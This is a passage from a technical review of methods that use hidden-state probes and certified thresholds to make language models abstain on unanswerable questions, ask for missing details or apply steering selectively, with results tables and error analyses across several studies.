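3. Freeze both, and have the system abstain or ask for more information whenever the score crosses the threshold.
4. Test it on fresh questions, counting both the unanswerable questions it answers and the good answers it withholds.

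### Two thresholds with separate limits

Neither the answerability score nor output confidence alone can separate correct answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions, so Wagner's system answers a SelfAware question only if both scores clear their thresholds. He allows the system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to return at most 50% of the model's wrong answers to answerable ones.

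A separate certification set tests whether the system meets these limits. Suppose the system answers none of the set's 41 unanswerable questions. If its true rate of answering such questions were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)⁴¹, which is about 5% when r is 7%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is therefore about 7%. The system is certified if the upper bounds for both kinds of error are within their limits.

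All four rules that Wagner compared received certificates for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of results comes from the test set and the other two from the certification set.

| Rule | Correct answers kept | Unanswerable questions answered | Wrong answers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence alone | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0 of 41 | 1 of 18 |
| Answerability alone | 7 of 16 (44%) | 0 of 41 | 2 of 18 |
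| Both thresholds | 12 of 16 (75%) | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 |
| Learned combination of both scores | 13 of 16 (81%) | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 |

The test set contained only 16 correct answers, so the two-threshold rule and the learned combination differ by a single answer. The 95% interval for 12 out of 16, or 75%, runs from about 48% to 93%. Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random divisions of the data. The two-threshold rule was certified in 68 of them and kept 59% of correct answers on average, so the 75% comes from a fairly lucky division. None of the 68 certified systems exceeded either limit on its test set.

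The smaller models did worse, with certificates in 18 to 32 of 100 divisions. Wagner writes that only the two-threshold rule earns a certificate for Qwen2.5 14B, but in his results the rule that uses answerability alone also earns one. It kept 6 of the 17 correct answers, while the two-threshold rule kept 8.

The 50% limit is loose. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so out of 100 such questions it would get about 42 right and 58 wrong. A system that kept 75% of the correct answers and just met the limit would pass on about 32 correct answers and 29 wrong ones. At the rate in the table, it would pass on about 10 wrong ones. Wagner could not certify a much tighter limit with so few examples, because passing on even 1 of 18 wrong answers gives an upper bound of 24%.

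On CREPE, where vocabulary gives less help, Wagner set a threshold that should let the system answer at most 15% of questions with false premises. Four of the five models earned certificates, but their systems answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the test set. A probe this weak cannot do much better. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a probe with an AUROC of 0.71 that lets through 15% of the false premises will let through

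Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.15) + √2 · Φ⁻¹(0.71)) = Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.40

of the sound questions. The threshold has to be stricter than that to leave room for sampling error.

### From judging a question to answering it

A model may recognise that a question is unanswerable when asked to judge it, but still answer when asked the question directly. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their dataset contains 1,852 questions about photographs, half of them unanswerable, for instance because the relevant detail is hidden or too small to make out. Other models wrote and checked the questions, and a human auditor confirmed 93 of 100 annotations. After He and Chen removed questions whose wording revealed the label, a classifier that saw only the question or only the photograph did no better than chance.

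When asked whether a viewer could reliably answer the question, eight open models flagged 78% of the unanswerable questions and 23% of the answerable ones. When given only the photograph and the question, they abstained on 11% of the unanswerable questions and 0% of the answerable ones. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates, therefore fell from 55 percentage points to 11. It fell from 63 points to 14 in three closed models, so the drop is not confined to small open models.

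He and Chen then computed a mean-difference direction from hidden states under the judging prompt and applied it to hidden states under the direct prompt. The AUROC was 0.90 in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 0.94 in the 7B version, within 0.02 of its value under the judging prompt. The ranking of questions carries over, but a threshold might not, because they re-centred the scores using labelled examples from the direct prompt.

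Rep2Act adds a linear classifier that reads the model's hidden states, and fine-tunes the model to write a token for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before its reply. At test time, the system averages the classifier's and the model's probabilities for each token, then inserts the more likely one. The share of questions that the model correctly answered or declined rose from 56.7% to 86.3% in the 3B model and from 59.3% to 88.7% in the 7B model. Because the test set is balanced, these figures imply that selectivity rose from 13 to 73 points in the 3B model and from 19 to 77 in the 7B model.

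Much of this gain does not require retraining. An earlier method, LVLM-LP, leaves the model unchanged and probes the scores it gives to possible first tokens. It reached 81.3% on the 3B model. When its probe flags a question, the system starts the reply with an apology and the word "because", and the model supplies the reason, which was often wrong. Only 26% of all its replies had correct content, compared with 30% for the original model.

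Retraining helped most when it targeted the decision itself. He and Chen also trained the model so that its hidden states got the same answerability scores under the direct prompt as under the judging prompt. This added only 0.7 points to the result of a simpler form of fine-tuning, probably because it affects the choice between the two tokens only indirectly.

### Asking for missing details

Abstaining is often a poor response in a conversation, because the user may be about to supply the missing information. Kamiński and colleagues built a gate that makes the model ask a clarifying question instead. They tested it on their 423 conversations in which details emerge gradually. A simulated user answered the model's questions using details that had not yet been revealed. They trained the probes on other conversations from the same set.

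Between 74% and 88% of the messages that the gate flagged did leave the task underspecified, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that flagged messages at random at the same rate. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
| Random gate | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
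| Probe gate | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Gate using the true labels | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Recap of the user's messages before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |

The probe gate clearly helped Granite and Gemma, made no clear difference in Ministral and hurt Qwen. Better detection would add at most 8 points, the largest gap between the probe gate and a gate that uses the true labels. The simple recap did at least as well as the probe gate in every model, and much better in Qwen and Granite.

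Accurate detection may help so little because a model can revise a premature answer when the missing detail arrives. In one conversation, a user described baking 6 trays of 12 muffins and selling them for $2 each. The gate failed to detect that a detail was still to come, and Qwen answered $144. The user then mentioned donating a quarter of the muffins, and Qwen corrected its answer to $108. Across all four models, conversations with a premature answer ended with a correct answer about as often as the others. The random gate's results also suggest that an unnecessary question can derail a conversation.

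### Deciding when to steer

A probe can also decide whether to change the model's hidden state, as in Sadeghi and Becker's selective steering. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) introduced another such method, MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), in which "abstention" means leaving the hidden state unchanged, not declining to answer.

MERA trains a linear probe on each layer to estimate the model's error, then calculates a push that should reduce it. For a linear score s = w·h + b, the shortest push that lowers the score to a target α is

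−(s − α)w / |w|²

where |w| is the length of w. The push is larger when the estimated error is larger, unlike steering with a fixed strength. MERA applies a correction only when a threshold set on calibration data guarantees an improvement. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* reports that the method corrected errors without making performance worse, and outperformed earlier methods across several datasets and model families. The same probe can also decide whether to answer, and Nguyen and colleagues adapted it in this way as a baseline for their component-based policy.

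This kind of gate needs a probe accurate enough to be selective. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a correctness probe had an AUROC of only 0.61 on medical questions. The probe's estimated chance of error was above 50% at over 93% of intermediate tokens, so the gate applied steering almost everywhere. Three versions of gated steering raised accuracy on 300 questions by 0.3 to 2.7 points, but these gains could be due to chance.

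### When the questions change

Lavi and colleagues' results suggest that a threshold can fail on new questions even if the probe still ranks them fairly well. Kamiński and colleagues also tested a gate that abstains on individual questions, always using a probe trained on other kinds of question. In Qwen and Granite, the gate flagged 94% to 99% of the maths problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within each dataset, the probe's scores still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones better than chance in seven of eight cases.

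Across all datasets, the gate made Qwen abstain on 86% of unanswerable questions and 64% of answerable ones, a selectivity of 22 points. With the gate, the four models responded correctly 52% to 61% of the time, counting a response as correct if it declined an unanswerable question or gave the right answer to an answerable one. The ungated models scored 32% to 43%, and a system that always abstained would score 50%. With a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary, the models scored 58% to 66%. No single threshold made the gate score as high as the instruction in either Qwen or Granite.

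*You Only Pass Once* (2026) sets the threshold without new labels, at a fixed percentile of the scores in the new set. The system therefore abstains on the same share of questions in every set, which is a mistake if the proportion of unanswerable questions varies. Even with this adjustment, a direction fitted to one dataset scored 0.744 on another, compared with 0.784 for a prompt that offered "cannot answer" as an option, with the same kind of threshold.

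Adjusting the threshold cannot help if the scores fail to rank the questions correctly. On two other image-question datasets, He and Chen's 3B system made the right choice between answering and abstaining only 57% and 55% of the time, up from 53% and 51% without their method. Its AUROCs there were 0.57 and 0.58, so hardly any of the gain on their own dataset carried over.

### Cheaper signals

A probe needs access to the model's weights and labelled training data, so it should do better than signals that need neither. Wagner's two-threshold rule would also work with P(IK), which did fairly well on SelfAware in Gemma 2 2B but much worse in the Qwen models. Sadeghi and Becker's probe was no better than first-token entropy at telling uncertain errors from confident ones. In Llama and Gemma, however, it beat entropy at detecting whether a model that had answered wrongly could reach the right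 answer by sampling again.

A system that can generate several answers can also check whether they agree. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared this check with a probe in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe estimates whether the model's answer will be correct, rather than whether the question is answerable.

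One version of the probe reads all the reasoning up to the final-answer line. Among the 70% of logic-puzzle answers it scored highest, 92.6% were correct, compared with 88.4% for a rule based on surface features such as length and token probabilities. But in more than half of the answers Kirin audited, the text the probe read already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe may partly have been scoring a finished answer.

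Another version reads only the first 48 tokens of the reply, and Kirin excluded replies that had already stated an answer by then. The baseline used the length and token probabilities of each finished answer, features of the question, and the agreement among four sampled answers. Adding the probe to this baseline changed the error rate, averaged over all possible levels of abstention, by −0.0004 on the logic puzzles (95% interval −0.0014 to 0.0005) and by +0.0004 on GSM8K (−0.0003 to 0.0010), so the probe made no measurable difference.

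The baseline had some unfair advantage on the logic puzzles because its question features included the correct option. The probe's scores also reflected more than agreement among the samples. Among the 1,855 logic answers on which all the samples agreed, the probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.69, although only 36 were incorrect.

The probe's main advantage is that it gives a verdict after 48 tokens of one answer, while the baseline needs four finished answers. To test whether an early verdict could save work, Kirin started six answers, kept the two that a probe preferred after 80 tokens, and returned the better of those. This solved 45.6% of 180 hard puzzles, compared with 40.6% when the model finished three answers and the probe chose among them. The difference could be due to chance, and early selection generated slightly more text, 868 tokens per question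 instead of 814.
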